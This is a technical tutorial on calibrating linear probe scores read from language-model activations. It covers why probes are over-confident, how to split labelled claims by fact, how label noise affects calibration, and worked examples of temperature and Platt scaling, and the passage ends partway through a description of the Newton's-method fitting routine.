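# Calibrating linear probe scores with Platt scaling and isotonic regression

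## What a probe score is and why it is not yet a probability

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads the internal state of a language model and gives each claim a score for how likely it is to be true. The scores tend to rank true claims above false ones, but they are often poor probabilities. For example, perhaps only 80% of the claims that a probe scores at 0.95 are true. To correct this, the researcher calibrates the trained probe by taking further claims with known answers and fitting a second, much smaller model, called the calibration map, which converts the score into a probability.

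Most practitioners calibrate probe scores with one of three methods. Temperature scaling divides the score by a single number. Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for a different kind of classifier, multiplies the score by one number and adds another. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, without assuming a fixed formula. Anyone who wants to filter out a model's false answers or send doubtful ones to a human reviewer needs such a method, because those decisions depend on how often a claim with a given score is true.

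### From activation to score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector, a list of numbers, for every token. This vector is called an activation, or a "hidden state" in many papers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 entries. A truth probe usually reads one activation per claim, at the last token, because each token's activation depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last can reflect the whole claim.

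Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used claims simple enough that the model had very likely learned the facts, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" (false) or a sentence denying that the Spanish word "nariz" means "giraffe" (true). For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, they read the layer-15 activation over the punctuation mark that ends the sentence. They had located that region by swapping activations between a prompt about Toronto and one about Chicago and recording which swaps moved the model's answer from "false" towards "true". Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, used a simpler rule and chose the layer where activations for true and false claims differ most, relative to the spread within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, counting from zero.

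The probe itself is one line of arithmetic. Write h for the activation, w for a list of weights of the same length and b for a constant. The probe computes

s = w·h + b

where w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The number s is the probe logit. It can take any value, and the sigmoid function squeezes it into the range 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

This p is the raw probability. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, 1 becomes 0.73, 2 becomes 0.88 and 4 becomes 0.98. Negating a logit changes p to 1 − p. Inverting the formula shows that s is the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), so adding a fixed amount to s multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Most of the faults below are easier to see on the logit scale than on the probability scale.

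The weights come from labelled claims, usually by logistic regression, which searches for the w and b with the lowest log loss on the training set. For a single claim the log loss is −ln p if the claim is true and −ln(1 − p) if it is false. A raw probability of 0.9 therefore costs 0.11 on a true claim and 2.30 on a false one, and 0.999 on a false claim costs 6.9. Most users add a penalty on large weights and minimise

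average log loss + (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights)

The penalty is called regularisation, and λ sets its strength. In scikit-learn, the Python library that Bao and colleagues and many others use, the corresponding setting is C, and a smaller C means stronger regularisation.

Marks and Tegmark propose an alternative that needs no search. They set w to the difference between the average activation of the true claims and that of the false claims. They argue that logistic regression can find a direction tilted away from the one that encodes truth when another feature overlaps with it. In their tests, the difference of means classified about as well as logistic regression and picked out directions with more causal influence on the model's output. For new claims of the same kind as the training claims, they also give a corrected version, known as linear discriminant analysis, that multiplies w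 by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix.

### Ranking and calibration

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that a random true claim scores higher than a random false one. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. Suppose three true claims have logits 2.0, 0.5 and −0.3, and two false claims have 0.1 and −1.2. Five of the six true–false pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Bao and colleagues used AUROC to check that a probe finds structure already present in the model rather than creating it. On claims about animal classes, their four types of probe all reached an AUROC of 1.0 with the trained Llama-3.1-8B, and between 0.50 and 0.58 after they replaced its weights with random numbers.

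*Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) defines a classifier as perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, the cases to which it gives probability p are positive with probability exactly p. For example, 80% of the claims to which a perfectly calibrated truth probe gives probability 0.8 are true. The paper defines the calibration error at level p as p minus the actual frequency, so if the probe gives 0.9 and 80% of those claims are true, the error is +0.1. When p is above one half, a positive error means over-confidence and a negative error means under-confidence. When p is below one half, the reverse holds.

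AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing function of the score leaves it unchanged. Tripling the logits of a perfectly calibrated probe, for example, cubes the odds, so claims that are true 70% of the time get a raw probability of 0.93, and claims that are true 90% of the time get 0.999. The probabilities are now badly wrong, but AUROC is the same. A high AUROC in a paper is therefore no evidence that the probabilities are right. Good calibration is also no evidence that a probe can tell true claims from false ones. A probe that gives every claim the base rate, the share of true claims in the set, is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

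A probe's classification can improve while its calibration gets worse. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain factual statements and tested them on questions about a supplied passage. On two question sets, SciQ and BoolQ, adding answer options or worked examples to the prompt improved the logistic regression probe's classification but worsened its calibration, and they suspect over-confidence is the cause. The best overall of their four probes was a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible gap. It was the only probe they had calibrated with Platt scaling, and they partly attribute its performance to that step.

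Calibration also holds only on average over the claims that share a score. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, studied simulated data where they could compute the true probability of each case. Among cases with the same output from a logistic classifier, the true probabilities varied widely around their mean. Claims with a calibrated score of 0.75 can therefore include some that are nearly certain and others that are close to a coin toss. Any function of the score alone gives all of these claims the same value.

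### How raw probabilities go wrong

The most common problem in probe work comes from having thousands of dimensions but only a few hundred labelled claims. With so many dimensions, some w almost always puts every true training claim above zero and every false one below, which means the data are separable. Doubling that w doubles every training logit and lowers the log loss, and doubling it again lowers the loss further. The loss approaches zero, but no finite set of weights minimises it, so the search keeps pushing the logits away from zero for as long as it runs.

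*The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) works out when training data are separable for normally distributed inputs. It builds on Thomas Cover's result that, in large samples, data with coin-toss labels are almost surely separable once the number of dimensions exceeds half the number of examples. For an activation with 4,096 entries, that means any training set of fewer than about 8,200 claims. If the labels are still random but 90% fall in one class, the threshold ratio of dimensions to examples drops from 0.5 to 0.255, which raises the figure to about 16,000 claims. When the labels depend on the inputs, as they do for a working truth probe, separation is easier, so even more claims are needed to avoid it. Real activations are not normally distributed, so these numbers are only a guide, but with fewer claims than dimensions, separation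 hardly depends on the distribution.

Bai and colleagues point out that very large weights turn the sigmoid into nearly a step function, with outputs near 0 or 1, which makes the classifier over-confident wherever the truth is uncertain. Clarté and colleagues measured this effect in a noisy setting where the data were separable below about 2.4 examples per dimension. In that separable range, the calibration error at level p tended to p − 0.5, so only half of the cases with an output of 0.75 were positive. This happens because, when the weights are enormous, only cases almost exactly on the boundary receive an intermediate output, and those cases are equally likely to be positive or negative. In practice, either the penalty or the optimiser's step limit stops the weights from growing. Neither is related to how often claims are true, so the scale of the raw probabilities is close to arbitrary.

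More data reduces over-confidence but does not remove it. Bai and colleagues proved that unregularised logistic regression is over-confident at every confidence level above one half, even when the logistic model is exactly right and examples far outnumber dimensions. The error is roughly proportional to d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. Their simulations, with 100 dimensions and between 400 and 10,000 examples, matched the theory closely. Logistic regression was also over-confident on 25,000 small photographs with 3,072 features each, where the theory's assumptions do not hold.

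Two errors combine to make the probe over-confident. The fitted weights are too large, and they point in a slightly wrong direction. The wrong direction adds noise to the logits, so they should be smaller, but the oversized weights make them larger. *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2018) gives an example in which the fitted coefficients are about 1.5 times their true size. That inflation alone would turn a true probability of 0.7 into 0.78 and 0.9 into 0.96. Classification hardly suffers. With ten examples per dimension, the unregularised classifier of Clarté and colleagues had a test error of 17.4%, against 17.3% for the best possible estimator given the same data, but it was still visibly over-confident.

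Regularisation counteracts over-confidence by penalising large weights, which shrinks the logits towards the constant. Clarté and colleagues found that the over-confidence at small λ becomes under-confidence at large λ. The errors roughly cancel at some value in between, but the common ways of choosing λ are not designed to find it. Validation accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold each claim falls, and AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In the simulations, choosing λ by validation log loss gave much less over-confidence than choosing it by error rate in most settings. The reverse was true with plentiful, noisy data, and with few examples log loss led to mild under-confidence. Two research groups can therefore train probes on the same claims and report the same AUROC, yet have raw probabilities that err in opposite directions because they chose different values of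 λ.

When the regularization strength λ is very high, logistic regression turns into the difference-of-means probe with a tiny scale. Its weights become proportional to the average true activation minus the average false one, divided by λ. However, nothing ensures that the difference-of-means score has the right scale. If every activation doubles, w doubles too, so the score becomes four times as large even though the claims are the same. If the scores within each class follow normal distributions with equal variance, the correct log-odds are a straight line in the score, with a slope of 1 divided by the within-class variance of the activations along the probe's direction. The plain sigmoid therefore has the right steepness only if that variance equals 1 in the layer's units.

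The score's zero point is also arbitrary. Marks and Tegmark's formula has no constant term, so a score of 0 need not fall on the boundary between true and false. Subtracting the mean activation from each claim's activation beforehand puts zero midway between the two classes if half the claims are true. The covariance correction fixes the scale, at least for normally distributed classes, but also omits the constant. When there are fewer claims than dimensions, the covariance matrix has no inverse, so the user has to substitute an approximation, which again affects the scale.

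If a probe has a constant, the constant reflects the base rate of the training set. In logistic regression without a penalty, the average raw probability over the training claims equals the share of them that are true. *Probability calibration*, in scikit-learn's user guide, calls this the balance property. Training sets for truth probes are often built to contain about half true and half false claims. Suppose a probe trained on such a set is applied to claims of which 10% are true, and that true claims have the same distribution of scores in both sets, as do false claims. The odds that a claim is true, before looking at its activation, have fallen from 1:1 to 1:9, so every logit should be lower by ln 9, about 2.2. A raw probability of 0.9 should then become 0.5. AUROC is again unaffected, since the correction moves all scores by the same amount.

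### Probes that come out nearly calibrated

A probe's raw probabilities can be well calibrated. If a fraction q of the claims with a certain score are true, giving them all probability q minimises their average log loss. It also minimises their Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A probe trained on either loss should therefore be close to calibrated without further adjustment, provided it has enough labels that the training set resembles new claims. In the scikit-learn guide's example, where the data follow a linear rule and the user has tuned C well, logistic regression returns accurate probabilities by itself, while the other classifiers compared are all biased in some way. The d/n result of Bai and colleagues is consistent with this, since the error vanishes as labels accumulate. Getting enough labels is hard with thousands of dimensions,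 but some researchers would still rather build calibration into the training than add a second model afterwards.

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for doing so in *Calibrating LLM Judges*. Their judge is a language model that reads a question and two candidate answers, reasons about them and gives a verdict on which is better. The probe, a single linear layer on the last-token activation from a middle layer of the judge, estimates whether the verdict is correct. They trained it on 4,000 examples, half from tasks with objectively correct answers and half from human preferences, for ten passes through the data with a small penalty on the weights. They used the Brier score as the loss and clipped the output to the range 0 to 1 instead of applying a sigmoid.

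Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. On held-out examples from the same sources, it ranged from 0.018 to 0.093 across six judges. When the same judges wrote down their own confidence, the ECE ranged from 0.074 to 0.213. Two other judges, built on a different architecture, gave mixed results, with ECEs of 0.058 and 0.068 for Llama Scout but 0.119 and 0.171 for GPT-OSS-20B.

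These are good numbers for a probe with about as many weights as training examples, or more. The squared-error loss is probably part of the reason. Raising a linear output above 1 for a true case increases the squared error, so training doesn't push the weights to grow without limit, even on separable data. Radharapu and colleagues compared losses directly. On the preference data with the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, ECE was 0.037 with the Brier loss and 0.164 with cross-entropy (log loss). For GPT-OSS-20B on the objective tasks, both losses gave an ECE of about 0.13. The comparison may unfairly favor the Brier loss, because the description of the method mentions only clipping as the way to turn an output into a confidence, and a probe trained on cross-entropy needs a sigmoid. Clipping its logits instead would turn a probability of 50% into a confidence of 0 and a probability of 73%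 into a confidence of 1.

The probes' built-in calibration was also worse on other data. On JudgeBench, a set of harder comparisons not used in training, their ECE was 0.048 to 0.135 for the first six judges. On RewardBench, where the judges are right more often, it was 0.067 to 0.190, worse than the judges' own written confidence for all six. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probes being conservative, and argue that caution is welcome where overconfidence is harmful. The difference in base rates probably explains much of the error. Averaged over all eight judges, verdicts were correct 63% of the time on the preference data used for training and 86% of the time on RewardBench, and a probe whose constant reflects the lower figure will give probabilities that are too low on the easier set. The comparison of losses also supports this explanation, since the cross-entropy probes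 had the lower ECE on RewardBench despite being worse on most of the other sets. A modest ECE does not guarantee good ranking. On JudgeBench, the probe for the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge had an ECE of 0.077 but an AUROC of only 0.58.

Results are less favourable with fewer labels. Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained probes to estimate whether a model's answer to a question is correct, using the last-token activation from either before or after the model answered. One experiment compared types of probe using 600 training and 400 test examples in each of three domains, and averaged the results over five open models. All probes used activations reduced to 128 dimensions by a standard method. They included two linear probes, logistic regression and ridge regression (which uses squared-error loss and a penalty on the weights), and multilayer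 probes, which are small neural networks.

| ECE by type of probe (Kale) | Factual, before | Logic, before | Maths, before | Factual, after | Logic, after | Maths, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.156 | 0.231 | 0.275 | 0.104 | 0.153 | 0.224 |
| Ridge regression | 0.220 | 0.308 | 0.331 | 0.222 | 0.263 | 0.332 |
| Multilayer, one hidden layer | 0.354 | 0.442 | 0.461 | 0.331 | 0.451 | 0.481 |
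| Multilayer, two hidden layers | 0.401 | 0.408 | 0.456 | 0.392 | 0.401 | 0.478 |

The multilayer probes are two to three times worse than logistic regression in most columns, which Kale attributes to overfitting. A probe whose outputs are all very close to 0 or 1 has an ECE equal to its error rate, so such a probe would have an ECE of 0.45 if it were right 55% of the time. This is the extreme form of the separable case, and a network with more parameters reaches it sooner. Logistic regression is also far from calibrated. With 128 dimensions and 600 examples, its d/n is about 0.21, which is in the range where Bai and colleagues found clear over-confidence in simulation. Kale also left the regularisation at the library's default.

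The ridge results complicate the case for the Brier loss. Ridge regression also minimises squared error on a linear output, but it did worse than logistic regression in all six columns, the reverse of what Radharapu and colleagues mostly found. The two studies differ in the number of labels, the strength of the penalty, the reduction to 128 dimensions and the task, so it is hard to say which difference matters. Still, the ridge results suggest that squared-error loss alone does not ensure good calibration.

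In Kale's experiments, adding labels reduced calibration error slowly. For probes that read the activation after the answer, ECE ranged from 0.21 to 0.29 across the five models with 25 training examples, and from 0.14 to 0.20 with 500. Even for the best model, the raw probabilities at 500 labels differed from the observed frequency by 14 percentage points on average.

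## Choosing and splitting the labelled claims

Extra training labels reduce calibration error so slowly that it is usually better to use some of them to fit the calibration map. Researchers can use a labelled claim to train the probe, help choose its layer and settings, fit the calibration map, or test the final probabilities. Each purpose needs its own claims, and researchers should divide them up before computing any scores. With 1,000 facts, for example, 600 might go to training, 100 to choosing the layer, 150 to the calibration set and 150 to the test. The calibration set's required size depends on the calibration method.

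### Using the same claims twice

The most damaging shortcut is to fit the calibration map on the claims that trained the probe. The probe's logits are more extreme on those claims than on new ones, and more often have the correct sign. The scikit-learn guide warns that a map fitted this way gives probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

Platt scaling replaces a logistic regression probe's logit s with A·s + B, which is equivalent to multiplying all the probe's weights by A and changing its constant. If the probe was trained without a penalty, its weights and constant already give the lowest possible log loss on its training claims. Fitting Platt scaling on those same claims therefore returns A = 1 and B = 0, which leaves the over-confident raw probabilities unchanged. If the probe was trained with a penalty, A comes out above 1 and undoes some of the shrinkage, because Platt scaling is fitted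 without a penalty.

The result is worse when the probe separates its training claims perfectly. Platt scaling's slope A then grows without limit, as unpenalised weights do, and isotonic regression returns a single step from 0 to 1. If such a probe classifies 75% of new claims correctly, about a quarter of them will get a near-certain probability for the wrong label.

Choosing the layer on the test claims does less harm, but it still makes the probe look better than it is. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes at every second layer of four models on 400 medical exam questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer. They reported the layer that did best on another 100 questions. As a check, they also trained probes on shuffled labels, which carry no information about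 correctness. These probes had an average AUROC of 0.488 across all layers, close to chance, but the best layers averaged about 0.56 and one reached 0.62. Picking the highest of 13 to 17 noisy numbers can produce a gain of this size. The gain is probably smaller for a probe trained on the true labels, since many neighbouring layers performed about equally well.

Mishra and colleagues fitted the calibration maps on half of the 100 held-out questions and tested them on the other half. They had already used both halves to choose the layer. With only 50 test questions, chance probably affects the results more than this reuse does, but choosing the layer on a separate set would have ruled out any effect of the reuse.

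### Splitting by fact

All versions of a fact should go into the same set. Assigning claims individually at random can put different versions in different sets, so the sets are no longer separate. Truth datasets contain many claims about the same fact because researchers paraphrase facts and build true/false pairs. For example, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) pairs the true statement "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" with a false one that names the Marine Corps instead.

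Testing a probe on paraphrases of its training claims inflates its score. Mishra and colleagues had a language model rewrite their 500 exam questions in other styles, such as clinical shorthand. A probe trained on 400 of the questions in textbook style had an average AUROC of 0.704 on the shorthand versions of all 500, but 0.631 on the 100 not used in training.

Splitting true/false pairs between the training and test sets can have the opposite effect. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained a probe to detect when a passage contradicts the model's stored knowledge. Each question came in two nearly identical versions with opposite labels. When Yen split the versions at random, held-out accuracy at one layer was 24%, far below chance, because many test rows had a near-copy in the training set with the opposite label. Keeping both versions on the same side of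 the split raised accuracy to 56%. A Platt map fitted to scores from the random split could slope downwards, giving higher probabilities to claims less likely to be true. Yen also concludes that accuracy under a random split does not show which layer is best.

Sometimes claims about several facts have to stay together in the split. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested a hidden-state probe that predicts whether a model has answered a question about a scientist correctly. The dataset contains several questions about each person. For a Llama model, AUROC was 0.90 when the researchers assigned questions individually, and 0.77 or 0.73 (the paper gives both figures) when they kept each person's questions together. Some of the difference may come from also switching from single test sets to five-fold testing. But a detector that relies mainly on how the model's answer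 shifts when keywords are removed changed by only about one point, which suggests that the hidden-state probe was partly recognising people. Prompts can leak between splits in the same way. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used different questions and system prompts for tuning their lie detectors and for evaluating them.

A simple way to enforce the grouping is to give every fact an identifier and use it to assign the fact to a set. *FactNet* (2026), which describes a large multilingual collection of facts, applies a hash function (a fixed rule that turns an identifier into a number) and takes the remainder after dividing by 100. Facts with remainders below 80 go to the training set, those from 80 to 89 to the development set, and the rest to the test set. Paraphrases written later automatically go into the same set as the original fact. *FactNet* discards any item that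 draws on facts from different sets.

Searching for identical strings is a weaker safeguard. *KinyaMed* (2026), whose corpus consists of sentences generated from a list of phrases, points out that an exact-match check misses leakage when a test phrase is contained in a longer training phrase. Its own matching code failed at first because the generator dropped the final full stop from phrases written as complete sentences, so those phrases no longer matched the sentences generated from them. At the time, 57 of the 100 phrases ended in sentence punctuation.

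Grouping also affects how much evidence a calibration set contains. For one question about p-values, a probe in the study by Mishra and colleagues gave the wrong answer a raw probability of 1.000 and the correct answer 0.003. These two large errors probably have a single cause. Treating the two answers as independent would make confidence intervals too narrow, so Mishra and colleagues resample whole facts when computing them. For the same reason, 200 claims made from 100 facts provide less evidence than 200 independent labels.

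### Balancing topics and styles

Once the facts are grouped, the split should be stratified by topic, so that each set contains about the same mix. Probes do better on some topics than others. In the medical study, average AUROC ranged from 0.71 for rheumatology to 0.86 for nephrology. If nephrology claims made up most of the calibration set, the calibrated probabilities for rheumatology claims would be overconfident. The overall mix should also resemble the claims on which the probe will be used. A different share of true claims is easier to correct for afterwards than a different mix of topics.

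Writing style may matter even more for calibration. For the Llama-3-8B probe, Mishra and colleagues found that the raw probability that best separated correct from wrong answers was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' questions, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial text. These cutoffs are noisy, because each comes from only 200 answers and many of the raw probabilities were near 0 or 1. The probe still had some ability to rank answers in every style, but the same score meant different things in different styles. A single map fitted on a mixture of styles could be right on average and wrong for each style, so the style and topic of every claim are worth recording and checking separately.

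Stratifying assumes that the probe will be used on the same topics as the labelled claims. If it will be used on new topics, the test set should contain only topics that appear in none of the other sets.

### Cross-fitting when labels are scarce

With only a few hundred labels, a separate calibration set takes a large share of the training data. Cross-fitting lets the same claims both train the probe and fit the calibration map. The researcher divides the facts into, say, five folds, trains a probe on four of them and scores the fifth, then repeats this until every fold has been left out once. Every claim then has a logit from a probe that was not trained on it. Any centring or dimension reduction has to be redone for each fold, since it is part of the training.

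There are two ways to use these logits. The first is to pool them, fit one map and retrain the probe on all the claims (`ensemble=False` in scikit-learn). The second, scikit-learn's default, is to keep all five probes, fit a separate map for each on the fold it did not see, and average the five probabilities for a new claim. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, trace it to Platt, who proposed it with three folds.

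A weakness of pooling is that the map is fitted to the scores of five probes and then applied to a sixth. The final probe is trained on 25% more claims than each of the first five, so its logits may be on a slightly different scale. The direction of the resulting error is hard to predict. Over-confidence tends to shrink as claims are added, so a map fitted to the first five probes may correct too much. But scikit-learn's setting C weighs the penalty against the total loss rather than the average. With C fixed, extra claims weaken the penalty and can make the final probe's logits larger, in which case the map corrects too little.

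Averaging avoids this mismatch because each map is applied only to its own probe. Running five linear probes takes almost no compute compared with running the language model. However, with 500 claims, each map gets only 100 labels, while the pooled map gets all 500. Averaging therefore suits temperature scaling and Platt scaling better than isotonic regression, which needs more labels.

Neither version replaces the test set. The default folds in scikit-learn don't account for claims that share a fact, so the user has to supply grouped folds. Tong and colleagues made theirs with `StratifiedGroupKFold`, which keeps groups together while balancing the classes across folds. Every fold needs both true and false claims, or the map fitted on it will be useless.

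If the probe is already trained, cross-fitting is unnecessary. The user can freeze the probe and fit the calibration map on new claims, but has to make sure that neither those claims nor paraphrases of them were in the probe's training data.

### Calibrating the score that will be used

A probe can score every token in a text, but the user usually wants one probability for a whole claim. Wu and Wei compare a probe that reads only the last token with one that scores every token, smooths the scores along the text and takes the maximum. A calibration map fitted to one kind of score does not fit the other, even if both come from the same probe.

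Combining token scores changes their distribution. Averaging usually narrows it, because high and low scores cancel out. Taking the maximum shifts it upwards, and more so for longer texts. If each token had an independent 1% chance of exceeding some threshold, the maximum over 50 tokens would exceed it about 40% of the time. Real token scores are correlated, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

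In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their deception probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. They scored each response by averaging its token scores, but their released code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all responses in the calibration data. When Cooney and colleagues replicated the probe and instead set the threshold at a 1% false-positive rate on the response averages, detection on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

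The fall means that the correct threshold was higher, so the original one would have flagged more than 1% of the honest calibration responses. This is perhaps surprising, since averages usually vary less than single-token scores. The honest responses with high averages may have been short and so contributed few tokens to the pool. A calibration map fitted to pooled token scores would go wrong in the same way as this threshold.

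The rest of the pipeline has to match too, including the prompt wording, layer and token position. Yen found that one pipeline inserted the beginning-of-sequence token twice for a Mistral model. Removing the duplicate changed both the selected layer and the probe's AUROC. A change like this requires refitting the calibration map.

### What counts as a true claim

A plausible ground truth comes from a source that is independent of the model being probed and that settles the claim as worded. The claim "The city has two million inhabitants" needs a date and a city boundary before anyone can label it. The researcher should set the rules for ambiguous and disputed claims before seeing any scores, because dropping hard cases afterwards makes the probe look better than it is.

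Databases are the easiest source of labels. Wu and Wei take true statements from Wikidata, covering 37 relations such as birthplace and political party, and make each false one by substituting an answer that is true of someone else. This method can produce a million examples, but a missing database entry does not prove a statement false. For example, a person listed only under the Army may also have served in the Marine Corps. Exams with answer keys are another common source. Experts write the wrong answers to be tempting, and Mishra and colleagues caution that these may not resemble the errors a deployed model makes. For a probe that will check a model's own answers, the best calibration claims are therefore answers from that model, checked against a reliable reference.

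A claim's truth also has to be distinguished from the model's belief about it. Cooney and colleagues built their set of prompted lies using only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, because they needed evidence that it knew the answer. This filter suits a lie detector, but for a truth probe it would remove the claims the model gets wrong, and the resulting probabilities would be overconfident in ordinary use.

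### Wrong labels

Even a good source contains errors, and they distort the calibration map in a predictable way. Suppose that a fraction q of the claims with a certain score are true, and that a fraction e of all labels is flipped at random. The claims labelled true are then the true ones with correct labels, q(1 − e), plus the false ones with wrong labels, (1 − q)e. The observed frequency is

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = q(1 − 2e) + e

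*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) gives this formula and credits it to earlier work by Natarajan and colleagues. With e = 0.1, a true frequency of 0.95 appears as 0.86, and 0.05 appears as 0.14. No group of claims can appear to be true more than 90% of the time. If the test labels have the same error rate, a map that gives 0.86 for claims that are true 95% of the time will look perfectly calibrated, while one that correctly gives 0.95 will look over-confident.

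The two kinds of error need not be equally common. If e₁ is the share of true claims labelled false and e₀ the share of false claims labelled true, the observed frequency is (1 − e₀ − e₁)q + e₀, a form that also appears in *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025). Mishra and colleagues found errors of only the first kind. Without an example of how to preserve a wrong answer, their rewriting model silently corrected the medical errors, so the claims became true but were still labelled false. Such errors lower high probabilities most and barely affect low ones.

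If you know the error rates, you can reverse the formula. *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise* (2019) does this by subtracting e₀ from the observed frequency and dividing by 1 − e₀ − e₁. With 10% errors in both directions, 0.86 becomes (0.86 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.95 again. But the division also magnifies sampling error, here by a quarter, and the result depends on the assumed rates. Assuming 5% errors in both directions would give 0.90.

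Label error rates are hard to estimate, and real errors are rarely random. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The model flagged 20% of the questions as having a wrong answer key and another 10% as having several correct answers or none. In a lie-detection dataset built from WMDP, it disagreed with the answer key for 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. Checkers can also disagree with each other. When Mishra and colleagues used two language models to judge 300 rewritten wrong answers, the first marked 40% of them as unfaithful at the stricter cutoff, while the second marked only one answer. Removing the doubtful items hardly changed the difference in AUROC between writing styles, but the effect on calibration could be larger because calibration is more sensitive to wrong labels at extreme scores.

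Checking a random sample of labels by hand gives a better estimate of the error rate. With 200 labels and an error rate of 10%, the 95% margin is about 4 percentage points either way. The sample has to be random. Checking only the claims where the probe confidently disagrees with the label will find many errors, but correcting only those leaves in place the wrong labels that the probe happens to match.

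## Fitting temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Once the labels and splits are in order, fitting the calibration map is quick. The probe stays frozen, and each claim in the calibration set contributes two numbers: its probe logit s and its label y, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Temperature scaling turns the logit into the probability

p = sigmoid(s / T), with T > 0

and Platt scaling turns it into

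p = sigmoid(A·s + B)

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with A = 1/T and B = 0. A value of T above 1 pulls all the probabilities towards 0.5, and a value below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. The probability equals 0.5 at a score of −B/A, so Platt scaling can move that point by changing B, while temperature scaling keeps it at 0.

Both methods choose the parameters that give the lowest average log loss on the calibration set:

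−(1/n) × Σ [y·ln p + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p)]

### An example with 100 claims

Suppose a probe assigns only two different logits to the 100 claims in a calibration set. Fifty claims have a logit of 1, and 10 of them are true. The other fifty have a logit of 7, and 45 of them are true. The raw probabilities are 0.73 and 0.999, while the observed frequencies are 0.20 and 0.90. The raw probabilities have a log loss of 0.91, worse than the 0.69 from giving every claim the base rate of 0.55.

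Platt scaling has two parameters and there are two groups, so it can match both frequencies exactly. The log-odds of 0.20 are ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386, and the log-odds of 0.90 are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197. Solving A + B = −1.386 and 7A + B = 2.197 gives A = 0.597 and B = −1.984. The probability now crosses 0.5 at a logit of 3.32 instead of 0.

Temperature scaling cannot match both. Its log loss is lowest where the sum of s × (p − y) over all claims is zero, which here means

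sigmoid(1/T) + 7 × sigmoid(7/T) = 6.5

Fitting gives T = 4.06, which maps logits of 1 and 7 to probabilities of 0.56 and 0.85. The fit weights each claim in proportion to its logit, so the group at 7 largely determines T, and the group at 1 gets a probability almost three times too high. No other T would fix this, because dividing a positive logit by a positive number leaves its probability above 0.5.

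| Calibration map | Output at logit 1 (20% true) | Output at logit 7 (90% true) | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw probability) | 0.73 | 0.999 | 0.91 |
| Temperature scaling, T = 4.06 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Platt scaling, A = 0.597, B = −1.984 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.41 |

Platt scaling never has a higher log loss than temperature scaling on the claims used for fitting, because temperature scaling is a special case of Platt scaling. Platt scaling can have a higher log loss on new claims if the calibration set was too small to estimate B well.

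*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends temperature scaling partly because it cannot reduce accuracy. For a probe with one logit per claim, it also cannot increase accuracy. All 100 raw logits in the example are positive, so a user who accepts claims scored above 0.5 accepts all of them and is right 55 times. Temperature scaling leaves that unchanged. Platt scaling puts the lower group below 0.5, and the user is then right 85 times. AUROC is the same for the raw, temperature-scaled and Platt-scaled scores because A is positive.

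### Running the fit

Neither fit can get stuck in a false minimum. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the log loss is a convex function of 1/T, so the sum of s × (p − y) only rises as 1/T rises. A simple way to find T is to start with one value of 1/T where the sum is negative and one where it is positive, test the midpoint, and keep halving the interval. Scikit-learn uses a similar but faster search.

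Even so, it is worth checking that the sum ends up near zero. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) found that a widely used implementation of temperature scaling often stopped before reaching the minimum. Over 2,184 experiments on tabular data, that implementation raised test log loss by 0.004 on average, while their own lowered it by 0.014. The maintainers have since fixed the fault.

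Platt scaling has two parameters to find, and the standard routine comes from Lin, Lin and Weng (2007), in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*. They prove that the loss is convex in A and B together, and that it has a single minimum unless all the scores are equal. Their routine uses Newton's method:

1. Start with A = 0 and B close to the log-odds of the base rate, so that every claim has nearly the same probability.
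2. Compute p for every claim, then the sums of s × (p − y) and of p − y. Both sums are zero at the minimum.
3. Compute the 2 × 2 matrix of second derivatives, in which each claim has weight p(1 − p), and solve for the change in A and B that would bring both sums to zero if the loss were exactly quadratic.
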